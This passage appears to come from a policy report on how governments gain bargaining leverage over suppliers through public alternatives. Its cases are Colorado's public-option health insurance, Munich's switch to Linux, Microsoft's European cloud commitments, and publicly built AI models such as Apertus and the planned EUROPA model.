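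Congress let extra subsidies for people who buy their own insurance expire, which had a larger effect in 2026 than anything in the Colorado law. Connect for Health Colorado (2026), the state exchange, estimated that its customers were paying $19 million a month more in premiums than in 2025. Enrolment on the exchange fell by only 2 percent, to 277,228, partly because a new state subsidy helped more than 176,000 people. *Colorado Health Insurance Premiums Expected to Increase by 10%* (Wilson, 2026) reports that regulators expect individual premiums to rise by about 10 percent in 2027, compared with a national median of 15 percent. The Colorado Option may have contributed to that gap, but the state also reviews other rates and pays part of insurers' most expensive claims.

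### What the evaluation found

Pohl and colleagues followed exchange customers from 2019 to 2025 and compared how premiums changed for those who eventually chose a Colorado Option plan and for similar people who never did. A simple comparison of premiums would be misleading because the people who choose these plans differ from those who don't; for instance, they are younger and more of them have low incomes. Comparing changes, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that stays the same over time.

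Colorado Option customers paid an estimated $33 less a month for bronze plans, the cheapest level of coverage, $18 less for silver plans and $14 less for gold plans. Those savings equal about 8, 3 and 3 percent of what other customers paid in 2022. Out-of-pocket spending, the part of medical bills that patients pay themselves, was about $222 a year, or 15 percent, lower.

The estimates for premiums probably include some savings that the law did not cause. People who move to a Colorado Option plan were often looking for a cheaper policy. If someone moves from a $530 plan to a $510 one, the study counts a $20 saving, even if an insurer would have offered a $510 plan without the law. Adjusting for age and income does not fully solve this problem.

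The method also can't show whether the Colorado Option put pressure on the rest of the market, because the comparison group bought insurance in that same market. If competition had lowered everyone's premiums by $20, the difference between the groups would not have changed. Average premiums for silver plans on the exchange give no sign of a large effect. They rose by 0.6 percent in 2022, 19 percent in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024. But millions of Americans were losing pandemic-era public coverage during those years and people were returning to their doctors, so premiums might have risen faster without the law.

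The evidence on hospital prices is also weak. Pohl and colleagues looked at 26 pairs of insurers and hospitals that went through the hearing process for 2024. The median price of a day in hospital fell from $4,365 to $4,304 for these pairs and rose from $3,514 to $3,563 for the others. Both changes are about 1.4 percent, and the researchers say they could be noise. But the figures include patients with other kinds of plan, whose rates the commissioner could not set, so prices for Colorado Option patients may have fallen more.

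The out-of-pocket savings are easier to explain, because the state designed the plans to offer free primary care and mental health visits and to charge fixed fees for many other services. Patients benefited from this design even where hospitals charged the same as before. The design and clearer labels on the exchange probably also helped enrolment grow. Small businesses showed much less interest, and only about 850 people had Colorado Option coverage through one in 2025.

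### Washington and Nevada

Washington was the first state to sell a public option. Its plans, called Cascade Select, began coverage in 2021. Private insurers run them under contract to the state, which caps their average payments to hospitals and doctors at 160 percent of Medicare rates. At first, hospitals could refuse to take part, and many did. In 2021, insurers could offer the plans in only 19 of the state's 39 counties. Pohl and colleagues put the plans' share of exchange enrolment at about 1 percent, far below the Colorado Option's first-year figure.

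In 2021, Washington's legislature required hospitals that treat patients in certain other state programmes to contract with at least one public option plan if the plans could not otherwise cover every county. The plans later reached nearly the whole state. It was harder for a hospital to give up patients from Medicaid or the state employees' plan than to turn down one small plan.

Nevada used its purchasing power similarly, but on insurers as well. Its 2021 law requires insurers seeking Medicaid managed care contracts to bid to offer the public option too. Those contracts are worth far more to most insurers than a new plan on the exchange, so refusing would be expensive. Doctors and hospitals in certain state programmes must also join at least one public option network. The plans went on sale for 2026 and are meant to bring premiums 15 percent below a reference level within four years. One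 year is too short to judge that target, especially since the extra federal subsidies ended that year.

### Whether Colorado had a public alternative

All three states ended up with plans run by private insurers. Critics of Colorado's compromise argued that it no longer deserved the name "public option", a dispute that Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms describes in *Heavily Modified, Colorado Public Option Appears to have Neutralized Industry Opposition* (2021). The critics are right if the term means a supplier that could replace private insurers, because only private insurers sell the Colorado Option.

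Supporters can reply that the commissioner's power over hospital rates substituted for a state insurer. Pohl and colleagues' interviewees generally thought the possibility of a hearing had pushed hospitals and insurers to settle. But the commissioner cannot lower rates that are already below the legal minimum of 165 percent, and an article in State of Reform, a health policy publication, argued that many hospitals charged less than that. The minimum helped persuade hospitals to accept the law, but it also limited what the law could achieve.

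A state insurer would also have shown the public what it cost to run the same plan without a profit. Instead, the commissioner has to get cost figures from private companies, which have resisted disclosing the details of their agreements with hospitals. Public hearings could have made some of this evidence public, but settlements have replaced them. When the last of the 2024 hearings was cancelled, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a patients' group, said the process was working but somebody still had to verify the savings.

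The threat of a state plan therefore did more to win legislation than to lower premiums. It helped Colorado obtain a power that insurers and hospitals had long resisted, and because that power is in a statute, it remained after the sponsors gave up the state plan. But the premium targets depend on a federal waiver that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has approved only through 2027. If CMS does not renew it, Colorado will lose the targets and have no state insurer to offer instead.

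## Microsoft and European governments, from Munich to the 2025 commitments

In 2003 Munich's city council chose to replace Microsoft's software even after the company had cut its price by 35 percent. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, gave up their state insurer once the industry had made concessions.

Munich ran Windows NT on about 14,000 desktop computers and was fairly satisfied with it. When Microsoft decided to stop supporting NT, the city had to replace it on Microsoft's schedule. Florian Schießl, a coordinator of the later migration, described this as "being totally at the mercy of an external party" in Interoperable Europe's *Declaration of Independence* (2011). The alternative was Linux, an open-source operating system whose code anyone may use and change, so the city could adapt the software itself and decide when to upgrade.

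### Microsoft's falling price

IBM and the German Linux distributor SuSE bid jointly against Microsoft. The figures come from city and company documents that Acohido (2003) obtained for *Linux took on Microsoft, and won big in Munich*.

| 2003 | Microsoft's bid | SuSE and IBM's bid |
|---|---|---|
| January | $36.6 million | $39.5 million |
| Late April | $31.9 million | $35.7 million |
| May 27 | $23.7 million | $35.7 million |

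Munich's consultant judged Microsoft's first bid cheaper and technically better, but recommended Linux because it suited the council's long-term aims. By late March most of the council seemed likely to agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, then visited the mayor, Christian Ude. Ude said Ballmer had interrupted a skiing holiday in Switzerland to offer extra discounts (c't, 2020). Microsoft said it was a scheduled business trip.

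The company added free training and let the city keep the same software for six years instead of the usual three or four. In its last offer it agreed to sell Word without the rest of Office for 4,000 computers, although it normally insisted on selling the programs together.

On May 28 the council voted 50 to 30 for Linux, which cost $12 million more than Microsoft's final bid. That difference isn't a reliable measure of how much the council valued its independence, because the final bid had arrived by fax only the day before. Christine Strobl, a councillor who championed Linux, said nobody had time to check it for hidden costs. The Linux offer cost $3.8 million more than Microsoft's April bid. Strobl also thought the discounts hurt Microsoft's case, because they suggested that it had been charging whatever it wanted all along.

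Munich's threat was credible because two established companies had priced the alternative and an outside consultant had recommended it. But Microsoft mostly offered money to a city that mainly wanted control over its upgrades. The six-year term came closest to giving it that control, but only postponed the next upgrade.

### Discounts for everyone else

During the visit, Ballmer told Ude about a coming 15 percent discount for all public bodies in Germany, which Microsoft and the federal interior ministry announced on April 10. The deal was already in preparation, so Munich was not the only cause. Microsoft was also worried about Linux elsewhere. In a leaked memo, a senior sales executive told staff to lose to Linux "under NO circumstances" and authorized $118 million in consulting discounts. Directions on Microsoft's *Anti-Linux Incentive Funds Revealed* (2003) predicted that the news could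 encourage customers to bargain harder.

By early 2004 Newham, a council in east London, had an outline agreement with Microsoft that included lower licence fees and, according to sources quoted in Information Age's *Windows redux*, free consultancy worth several hundred thousand pounds. The Register's *Savage discounts from MS flush OSS desktop from London council* credits the deal to an open-source desktop that Newham had tested and was ready to install, but Information Age reports that council insiders had found open-source software inadequate for connecting departments. If Information Age's report is right, Microsoft made concessions to prevent a switch that might never have happened.

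Eddie Bleasdale, whose firm designed Newham's alternative, warned that the council would probably not have a working substitute when its new contracts came up for renewal. The discounts also hurt Munich, because cities that accepted them would not share the cost of developing Linux for local government. If that work cost €3 million a year, ten cities could split it for €300,000 each. Frankfurt announced that it was staying with Microsoft on the day Munich voted to leave.

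### Leaving Windows and going back

The migration was slow. In early 2004 about half of the small firms that supplied Munich's specialist programs had no plans to adapt them to Linux. The city then paused the project to study patent risks. Its departments had also run their own computer systems and accumulated 13,700 document templates, almost one per employee. By August 2008 only about 1,200 computers ran Linux, though 8,500 already used the open-source office suite OpenOffice.

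By 2012 Munich had moved about four-fifths of its roughly 15,000 workplaces to Linux, and the project team and a deputy mayor signed the final acceptance report in late 2013, according to Joinup's *LiMux the IT evolution* (2013). Mayor Christian Ude put the savings on licences at more than €4 million.

In November 2017, under a new mayor, Dieter Reiter, Munich's council voted to return to Windows. Silicon UK reported a cost of €49.3 million for 29,000 desktops, part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's computing. Kristina Frank, a conservative councillor, told The Register's *Munich council* (2017) that the city had found it very hard to communicate with other authorities. She said its technology was 10 to 15 years behind the market because it had to develop everything itself. Another defender of the return told Intellectual Property Watch (2018), "Munich cannot do this alone, it is not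 our job to develop software."

Supporters of Linux saw the decision as political. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* cited Reiter's sympathy for Microsoft, the company's new headquarters in the city, and a critical study by Accenture, a Microsoft partner. The Free Software Foundation Europe argued that the city's real problems were organizational and that a different operating system would not solve them. Politics clearly mattered, since the vote followed party lines. But Munich's isolation was also a real difficulty, and even a better-organized city would have had to pay for its own software.

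The council changed course again in November 2020, when it gave priority to open-source software, according to Stadtrat München's *Digitale Souveränität als strategisches Leitprinzip I* (2025). The coalition that took over in 2026 has agreed to make open source the standard for the city's purchases until 2032, according to heise online's *Munich's IT transition*. The coalition also has to save about half a billion euros a year, which makes licence fees less attractive but leaves little money for a migration. After so many reversals, Microsoft has reason to wait for the next election before conceding much.

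### The commitments of April 2025

By 2025 European governments had a different worry, that an American government might order American cloud companies to hand over data or cut off a customer. Much of the governments' work had moved to cloud services, which run on the supplier's computers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European market. Politicians discussed building European replacements.

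On April 30, 2025, Microsoft announced commitments to Europe and acknowledged that governments might consider "public financing to support European home-grown offerings". The table covers the promises on continuity, oversight and data. Microsoft had made the data promise before.

| Promise | Form | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contest in court any government's order to suspend cloud operations in Europe | Clause in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission | Microsoft has to fight the order but may lose |
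| Let European partners keep services running if a court forces Microsoft to stop | Arrangements with partners, who get rights to backup code stored in Switzerland | The partners must be able to run the services |
| Put European datacentre operations under a board made up of European nationals | Company structure | The American parent still owns the business |
| Challenge government demands for customers' data where the law allows | Customer contracts, with compensation if a disclosure breaks EU law | Microsoft must obey a valid order if its challenge fails |

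A year later, Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) reported that the clause on suspension orders was in its contracts with European national governments and the Commission. The commitment is enforceable because a government could sue if Microsoft obeyed an order without contesting it. But if Microsoft contested the order and lost, the government would still lose the service, even though Microsoft had kept its promise.

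Suppose a ministry sees a 2 percent chance each year of a suspension order, and the courts would block half of such orders. The clause then cuts the yearly risk of losing the service to 1 percent, provided that Microsoft would otherwise have complied and that the court acts before the order takes effect. If the court acts too late, the ministry would depend on the European partners, who would need trained staff and enough computers as well as the code in Switzerland.

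The clause costs Microsoft little, because the company pays for a lawsuit only if an order comes, and it would probably want to sue anyway to protect its European revenue. Even a weak threat of replacement could therefore win a promise like this. The threat was fairly weak, because moving a government off Microsoft's cloud is difficult and expensive, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) pointed out when Microsoft made its announcement.

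Microsoft had other reasons to reassure Europe. The European Union and the United States were in a tariff dispute, and European regulators could make it harder for the company to do business. The 2025 commitments are therefore weaker evidence of leverage than the Munich case, where Microsoft had cut its price step by step while a named rival was bidding. In 2025, no government had made a comparable offer to anyone else.

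### What American law can override

Six weeks after the announcement, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Senators asked him to guarantee under oath that American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without France's agreement. He could not, according to PPC Land. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction, including data stored abroad. ActuIA reported that Microsoft's witnesses said the company had to comply with valid orders.

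A contract with France cannot release an American company from American law, so Microsoft can't promise to disobey an American order. It can promise to use every legal means of resisting one and to pay compensation afterwards.

In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, gave a more reassuring account to an inquiry in the lower house. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), de Bilbao testified that a CLOUD Act demand for the content of customers' files needs a judge and evidence of a serious crime. De Bilbao added that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities and that its contracts obliged it to contest every request. This testimony is compatible with what Carniaux said, since the absence of past disclosures does not guarantee that there will be none in the future.

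Outsiders also can't fully check the record. Google's witness told the same inquiry that American law lets the company report intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

Customers can reduce the risk to their data by encrypting it and keeping the keys outside Microsoft's cloud, so that Microsoft could hand over only unreadable files. But encryption does not prevent a loss of service, so a ministry that holds its own keys would still lose its email if Microsoft had to switch the service off.

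### Products sold as sovereign

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services that promise customers more control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed these products for Stanford University in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They found that American companies had expanded them to keep their access to foreign markets, even though they are more expensive and complicated to run. The companies seem to be responding to the prospect of being replaced, but the products often change the form of a government's dependence without ending it.

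The mildest version adds encryption and local data storage to a cloud that the American company still runs. Meinhardt and colleagues read Microsoft's and Amazon's promises to fight orders and pay compensation as an implicit admission that these services remain exposed to American law.

Other services put a local company in charge. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software on computers physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu and has no control over its operations, which makes it much harder for an American court to reach Bleu's data. But Bleu still needs Microsoft's technology, so its customers would have little protection if Microsoft raised its fees or an export ban stopped software updates.

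Some government agencies, mostly in defence and security, use versions that are completely disconnected from the supplier's network. These can keep working after a cut-off, though the survey notes doubts about how isolated some of them are.

France got partner-run clouds largely through a purchasing rule. Its SecNumCloud standard for sensitive data excludes providers under American control. Google's witness told the French inquiry that this rule and the government's 2021 cloud policy had convinced the company it could no longer sell directly in that part of the market. Google therefore supplied its technology to S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales, whose largest shareholder is the French state. S3NS received the certificate in December 2025, after five years, for infrastructure and platforms but not for office software. Google described S3NS as a new competitor to the large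 cloud companies. Microsoft's 2025 promises to European governments did not go as far as the S3NS arrangement.

Sovereign AI products raise the same problem. Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI lets governments adapt its models to local needs and can help them run the models on local computers, but governments cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI has also shelved a British data centre project on its own initiative. James Landay, who co-wrote the survey, argues in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that governments should choose carefully where to accept dependence, since most cannot avoid it.

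Microsoft continued to add controls in October 2026, when it was introducing European oversight of its engineers' access to customers' systems, as well as AI tools that run on a customer's own hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). Local tools have looked more useful since two AI models were shut down in June 2026.

### Open-source offices in 2026

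Several public bodies are again trying to leave Microsoft's office software, or at least to keep that option open. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein chose to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice, change its email system, and move to Linux some years later. Councillors in Karlsruhe cited that plan when they proposed signing with Microsoft for three years instead of four and using the time to prepare an open-source replacement, according to the Stadt Karlsruhe minutes. A shorter contract is an easy way to improve a city's bargaining position, because the city can threaten to leave sooner.

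In July 2026 Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate over dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026). The contract is far larger than Munich's in 2003, but postponing it does not by itself give Ireland a rival bid.

Bavaria's state government has planned a large Microsoft purchase while Munich, the state capital, returns to open source. An opposition speaker quoted in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 68. Plenum* (2026) complained that the purchase would deepen the state's dependence on the United States when Bavarian and European companies could do the work. If it goes ahead, Munich may again have trouble exchanging documents with the authorities around it.

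In November 2026, Outlook and Teams failed while European leaders were meeting in Dublin to discuss AI. *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (Stan, 2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral and President Emmanuel Macron renewed their calls for less reliance on American technology. Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders doesn't cover ordinary breakdowns, and a ministry can keep working through one only if it has another system ready.

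## Public AI models: the proposals and what has been built

A ministry that wants a backup AI system could get one from the state. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), security technologist Bruce Schneier proposed that the US government fund AI models and offer them as a public service. Private models would stay on the market, but to compete, their makers would have to match or beat the public model's "baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices."

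This resembles the Tennessee Valley Authority's role as a yardstick for electricity. The government would run its model permanently rather than offer to cancel it in return for promises from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most later proposals work the same way.

### What supporters expect

Schneier returned to the idea with the researcher Nathan Sanders after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a public fund that would hold half the stock of the large AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) share Senator King's worry about the conflict of interest the fund would create. They point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. A public model would let the state influence companies without sharing their profits.

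Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) is the proposal closest to a bargaining threat. They proposed that the US government own data centres, train models and hire its own experts, and regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They argued that even if only agencies could use the public system, private suppliers would face more competition, because the government could do the work itself when their offers were poor. Knowing this, contractors would have to charge less and deliver on time. Government experts could also better judge whether a bid was fair, as Brazil's health ministry could with drug prices.

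In May 2026 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, and guaranteed markets for AI that solves public problems. His main concern was that AI's benefits would not reach the public without deliberate investment, according to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). That concern is a reason to build a public model even if private developers never change their terms.

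Whether a baseline puts pressure on companies depends on how good the public model is. Suppose a commercial assistant is worth €300 a year per employee to a ministry and costs €200, so the ministry gains €100. A public model costs €20 to run. If it is worth €90, the ministry would gain only €70, and the company can ignore it. If its worth rises to €150, the ministry would gain €130 by switching. The company then has to cut its price by €30 or add something the ministry values as much, such as outside audits. A very transparent model that does the work badly will therefore put little pressure on companies to be transparent, unless customers care a great deal about openness.

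### Whether a government could build one

Critics doubt that a government model would ever be good enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicts that it would be obsolete before it was finished, and cites Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at launch after years of preparation. The state would have to outbid some of the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, while legislators fought over where to put the data centres. Whoever held power could also influence which newspapers and other sources the model treated as reliable.

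Lockwood, an AI infrastructure specialist who has worked in government supercomputing, thinks staffing would be the biggest problem. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) responds to Sitaraman and Pascal's hope that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood argues that experts will keep leaving for private companies unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

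Lockwood also disputes the bargaining argument, saying that advanced supercomputers arrive late because building something for the first time is risky, so threatening to do the work in-house would not make suppliers deliver on time. This is convincing for delays that nobody can control, but less so for a supplier's prices or its rules on customers' data, which the supplier can change whenever it has a reason to.

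In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) accept that inefficiency in public institutions is a valid concern, but point out that such institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. A ministry would not have to write the software itself, because public money could also support nonprofit developers or a joint venture of several countries modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus.

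New York City's experience supports the critics. The city spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026). But the chatbot was a single application, so Switzerland is a better test of whether public institutions can train a large model.

### Apertus

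EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say in the technical report *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages, and that about 40 percent of the material was not in English.

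The team published the model, its training data and its code. It used only openly available material and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them. It also applied the requests in place in January 2025 to copies of the web that others had collected earlier. A modified training method made the model much less likely to repeat its training data word for word.

The Swiss state already owned the necessary computer, the Alps supercomputer, which has about 11,000 advanced chips. Lu and colleagues report that its launch prompted the decision to build a model. As with the dam at Muscle Shoals, taxpayers had already paid for the most expensive part. A country without such a machine would still have to pay for one.

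Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. Lu and colleagues list no cost for it, but their figures for two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, imply a rate of about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the final training run would have cost $12 million. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the computing needed to develop a model costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. For Apertus, that would be $14 million to $48 million, excluding salaries.

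Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone could download. The table shows percentage scores for the 70-billion-parameter version and for similarly sized models from the American company Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. The first two rows compare finished chat models. The other rows compare the models before their final training as chat models, and use a slightly older version of Meta's Llama.

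| Test | Apertus | Llama (Meta) | Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Everyday cause and effect, many languages (XCOPA) | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus did best on everyday reasoning in many languages. Surprisingly, it scored below both foreign models on a test about Switzerland that its own developers wrote. It was also weak in mathematics and programming. Its developers had not yet used a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers, although most of its competitors had.

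The best closed models, which only their owners can run, were further ahead. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in the Swiss canton of Ticino that works with Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Magnolfi gave this estimate to Ibrahim (2026) for *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Part of the gap may come from respecting copyright and publishing everything. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, told Ibrahim that fully open developers must do without some data, which affects performance. But OLMo 2, another model with published data, scored 77.9 on the English knowledge test with fewer than half as many parameters as the Swiss model. OLMo 2 concentrates on English, so the Swiss team's choice to cover so many languages probably contributes to the gap too.

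The team released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026, and plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. Version 1.5 can process images and audio and is better at following instructions and reasoning, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). In the same source, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community manager knew of at least 70 organizations or projects using it. Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents. It suits the migration office there because the office's files are confidential and in several languages. Liip, a Zurich software firm, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions. Version 1.5 narrowed the gap with commercial models, but its answers still departed too often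 from the sources it had been given, and Liip had not used it for any client.

Nighohossian was wrong, at least in Switzerland, to doubt that a public body could finish a model, but partly right that the model would look dated. Magnolfi called two years "enormous" in a field that advances every three months, though that gap evidently did not matter much for translation in Ticino.

### EUROPA and other national programmes

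The European Union has set a more ambitious goal. In February 2026 the European Commission invited bids to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and in June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The model is to be open-source, cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The award gives the consortium the means to train the model, but that level of performance is still a goal.

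EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, announced that EUROPA will get up to 2.5 percent of their capacity for one year. If those machines had 60,000 suitable chips in total, an illustrative figure, EUROPA would get up to 1,500, or about 13 million hours of chip time. That is roughly twice what Apertus used and far less than frontier developers use.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to quality. The call encouraged mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. An experienced team can get much more from the same computers. DeepSeek V3's final training took less than half as many chip hours as Apertus's.

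An earlier EU project, OpenEuroLLM, shows that computing time alone is not enough. The group of 20 institutions has received more than 10 million chip hours, but Tan and colleagues, some of whom have funding from the project, call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" beside the best private open-weight families. They also think Europe spread its resources too thinly when countries each trained a model for their own language.

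Singapore's SEA-LION team trained its first models from scratch, partly because the licence of Meta's early Llama model forbade commercial use. Once better models were available on looser terms, the team trained those further on Southeast Asian languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. Its 70-billion-parameter version needed about 76,000 chip hours, just over 1 percent of what Apertus took. The team later moved to a 27-billion-parameter model because users in the region could not afford to run the larger one. It has also adapted Apertus.

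Indian developers have built models, including AI4Bharat's Airavata and Sarvam AI's Sarvam-1, for Hindi and other major Indian languages. South Korea's government gives chips and data to company-led teams in a competition that eliminates some of them at each stage. It chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two the following January, including one led by the internet company Naver.

Other governments are paying for computers and leaving researchers or companies to build the models. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 includes a public AI supercomputer, which is still a plan. A California law of 2025 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the state must find the money before it can be built. The US government started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot that gives researchers computing time. Sitaraman and Pascal complained in 2024 that the pilot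 depended on contributions from the dominant AI companies. Such a programme would be a weak alternative in a dispute with those companies, since they could withdraw their contributions.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government can have some alternative to a frontier developer without building anything, by running an open-weight model on its own computers or a local company's. The model's maker cannot switch off that copy or see what officials type into it.

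Open-weight models reduce what a public model adds to the government's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a deal worth 100, an open-weight model worth 55 to the government would raise its share from 50 to 55 under the outside-option principle. A public model worth 45 would then add nothing, because the government would choose the open-weight model if the talks failed. When Apertus came out, Llama and Qwen were already free to download and better at most tasks.

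The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and American companies use them. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor has built on a Chinese base model. These companies could pay for American closed models, so their choice is good evidence that open-weight models are a realistic substitute for closed ones in some work.

Some American politicians see Chinese models as a security risk and want to bar the government from using them. Such a ban would weaken the government's bargaining position. In the example above, a government that barred the model worth 55 would be left with its public model worth 45, and its share of the deal would fall back to 50.

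Relying on private companies for open-weight models has other drawbacks. Tan and colleagues note reports that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and that Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Llama's licence also lets Meta revoke permission to use the models. A government can keep a copy it has already downloaded, but the copy will fall further behind the frontier each month, and the government's alternative will lose value unless a newer open-weight model appears.

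Most companies also publish little about how they trained their models, so a ministry can test a model's answers but can't check what went into it. Open-weight models often come without the monitoring and safety work that a finished service includes, so someone has to provide these, along with the chips to run the model and the software around it. In Liip's tests, one wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search system didn't find the latest figures.

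A public model is therefore most useful as insurance against the loss of private open-weight models. Everything needed to reproduce Apertus is public, so another country could continue the work if Switzerland stopped. But private models are still more popular. In January 2026 people were downloading one small version of Llama about six million times a month, more than Apertus's total downloads in its first year.

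### Which public tasks these models can do

In their guide, Lu and colleagues advise governments to choose how to obtain AI task by task. An agency can pay to use a company's model over the internet, rent a private copy, adapt an open-weight model or train its own. Commercial models are often suitable for routine work that involves no sensitive data. Governments have more reason to control the model when a failure or a leak would do serious harm. Several of the guide's contributors helped build Apertus or SEA-LION, which gives them useful experience but may also incline them toward building models.

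The table combines their examples with the experience of the Apertus users whom Ibrahim interviewed.

| Task | What can do it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Translating confidential documents | A public or open-weight model | Ticino has chosen Apertus |
| Serving speakers of less common languages | An open-weight model with further training | SEA-LION |
| Searching an agency's own files | A bought model running in a controlled environment | A Singapore agency analyses 30,000 cases a quarter this way |
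| Answering residents' legal or practical questions | A reliable model tied to checked sources | New York's chatbot failed; Liip does not yet use Apertus for clients |
| Programming and tasks with many steps | Mostly commercial or leading open-weight models | Artificialy finds Apertus behind other open-weight models |

Lu and colleagues doubt that governments can compete in fields that a few commercial suppliers already dominate, and they count translation among them. Ticino's choice suggests an exception when the documents are sensitive and the languages include Romansh. A commercial service may be unsuitable for a migration file even if it translates better on average.

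The guide also recommends small early projects, such as test sets in local languages and trial training runs. These give a government experience it could not gain quickly later, which makes any future threat to build a public model more credible.

The last row of the table matters most for negotiations with frontier developers. A state that can translate documents with its own models may demand better terms for translation. It has much less leverage when it wants a model that can find software flaws or carry out a long project, because its own models cannot do that work.

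### Whether any developer has changed its terms

No frontier developer is known to have changed a price, a contract or a safety commitment because of Apertus, SEA-LION or the plan for EUROPA. Lu and colleagues write that domestic models may increase a country's bargaining power with foreign suppliers, but they give no example. Sanders and Schneier call Apertus only "suggestive" of how public institutions could put pressure on companies.

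Apertus may still help regulators judge how developers treat data. A company that says it cannot honour website owners' objections retroactively now has to explain why a Swiss university team could. It can reply that Apertus is a weaker model, partly because the team left out data. Before using the comparison, regulators would need to know how much leaving out that data reduced performance, which they can't determine from the test scores alone.

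The case that open-weight models have influenced a frontier developer is stronger for private models than for public ones. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company needed a different open-source strategy, soon after DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The timing fits a response to competition, although OpenAI had other reasons to want developers using its models. The release gave governments another free alternative, but it came with no promise about testing or continued access to OpenAI's best models.

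Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos, a model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly, before Canada announced its supercomputer, according to The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney cited this access as an example of the continuing role of American companies in Canada, and said that the country's conversation with the United States was not adversarial. The supercomputer is unlikely to be the reason for Anthropic's decision, since Canada had not yet built it.

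## Plans for a public developer at the frontier

The computing for Switzerland's Apertus cost tens of millions of dollars, and the model still came out about two years behind the best American ones. Two plans describe what it would take for middle powers to catch up. These are states such as Canada, Germany and Japan that have technical and economic weight but no frontier developer. One plan projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. The other puts the cost of the whole effort at $500 billion over four years.

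### The Blueprint

The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The paper, whose 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that no middle power could afford to stay at the frontier alone and proposes that a group of them do it together.

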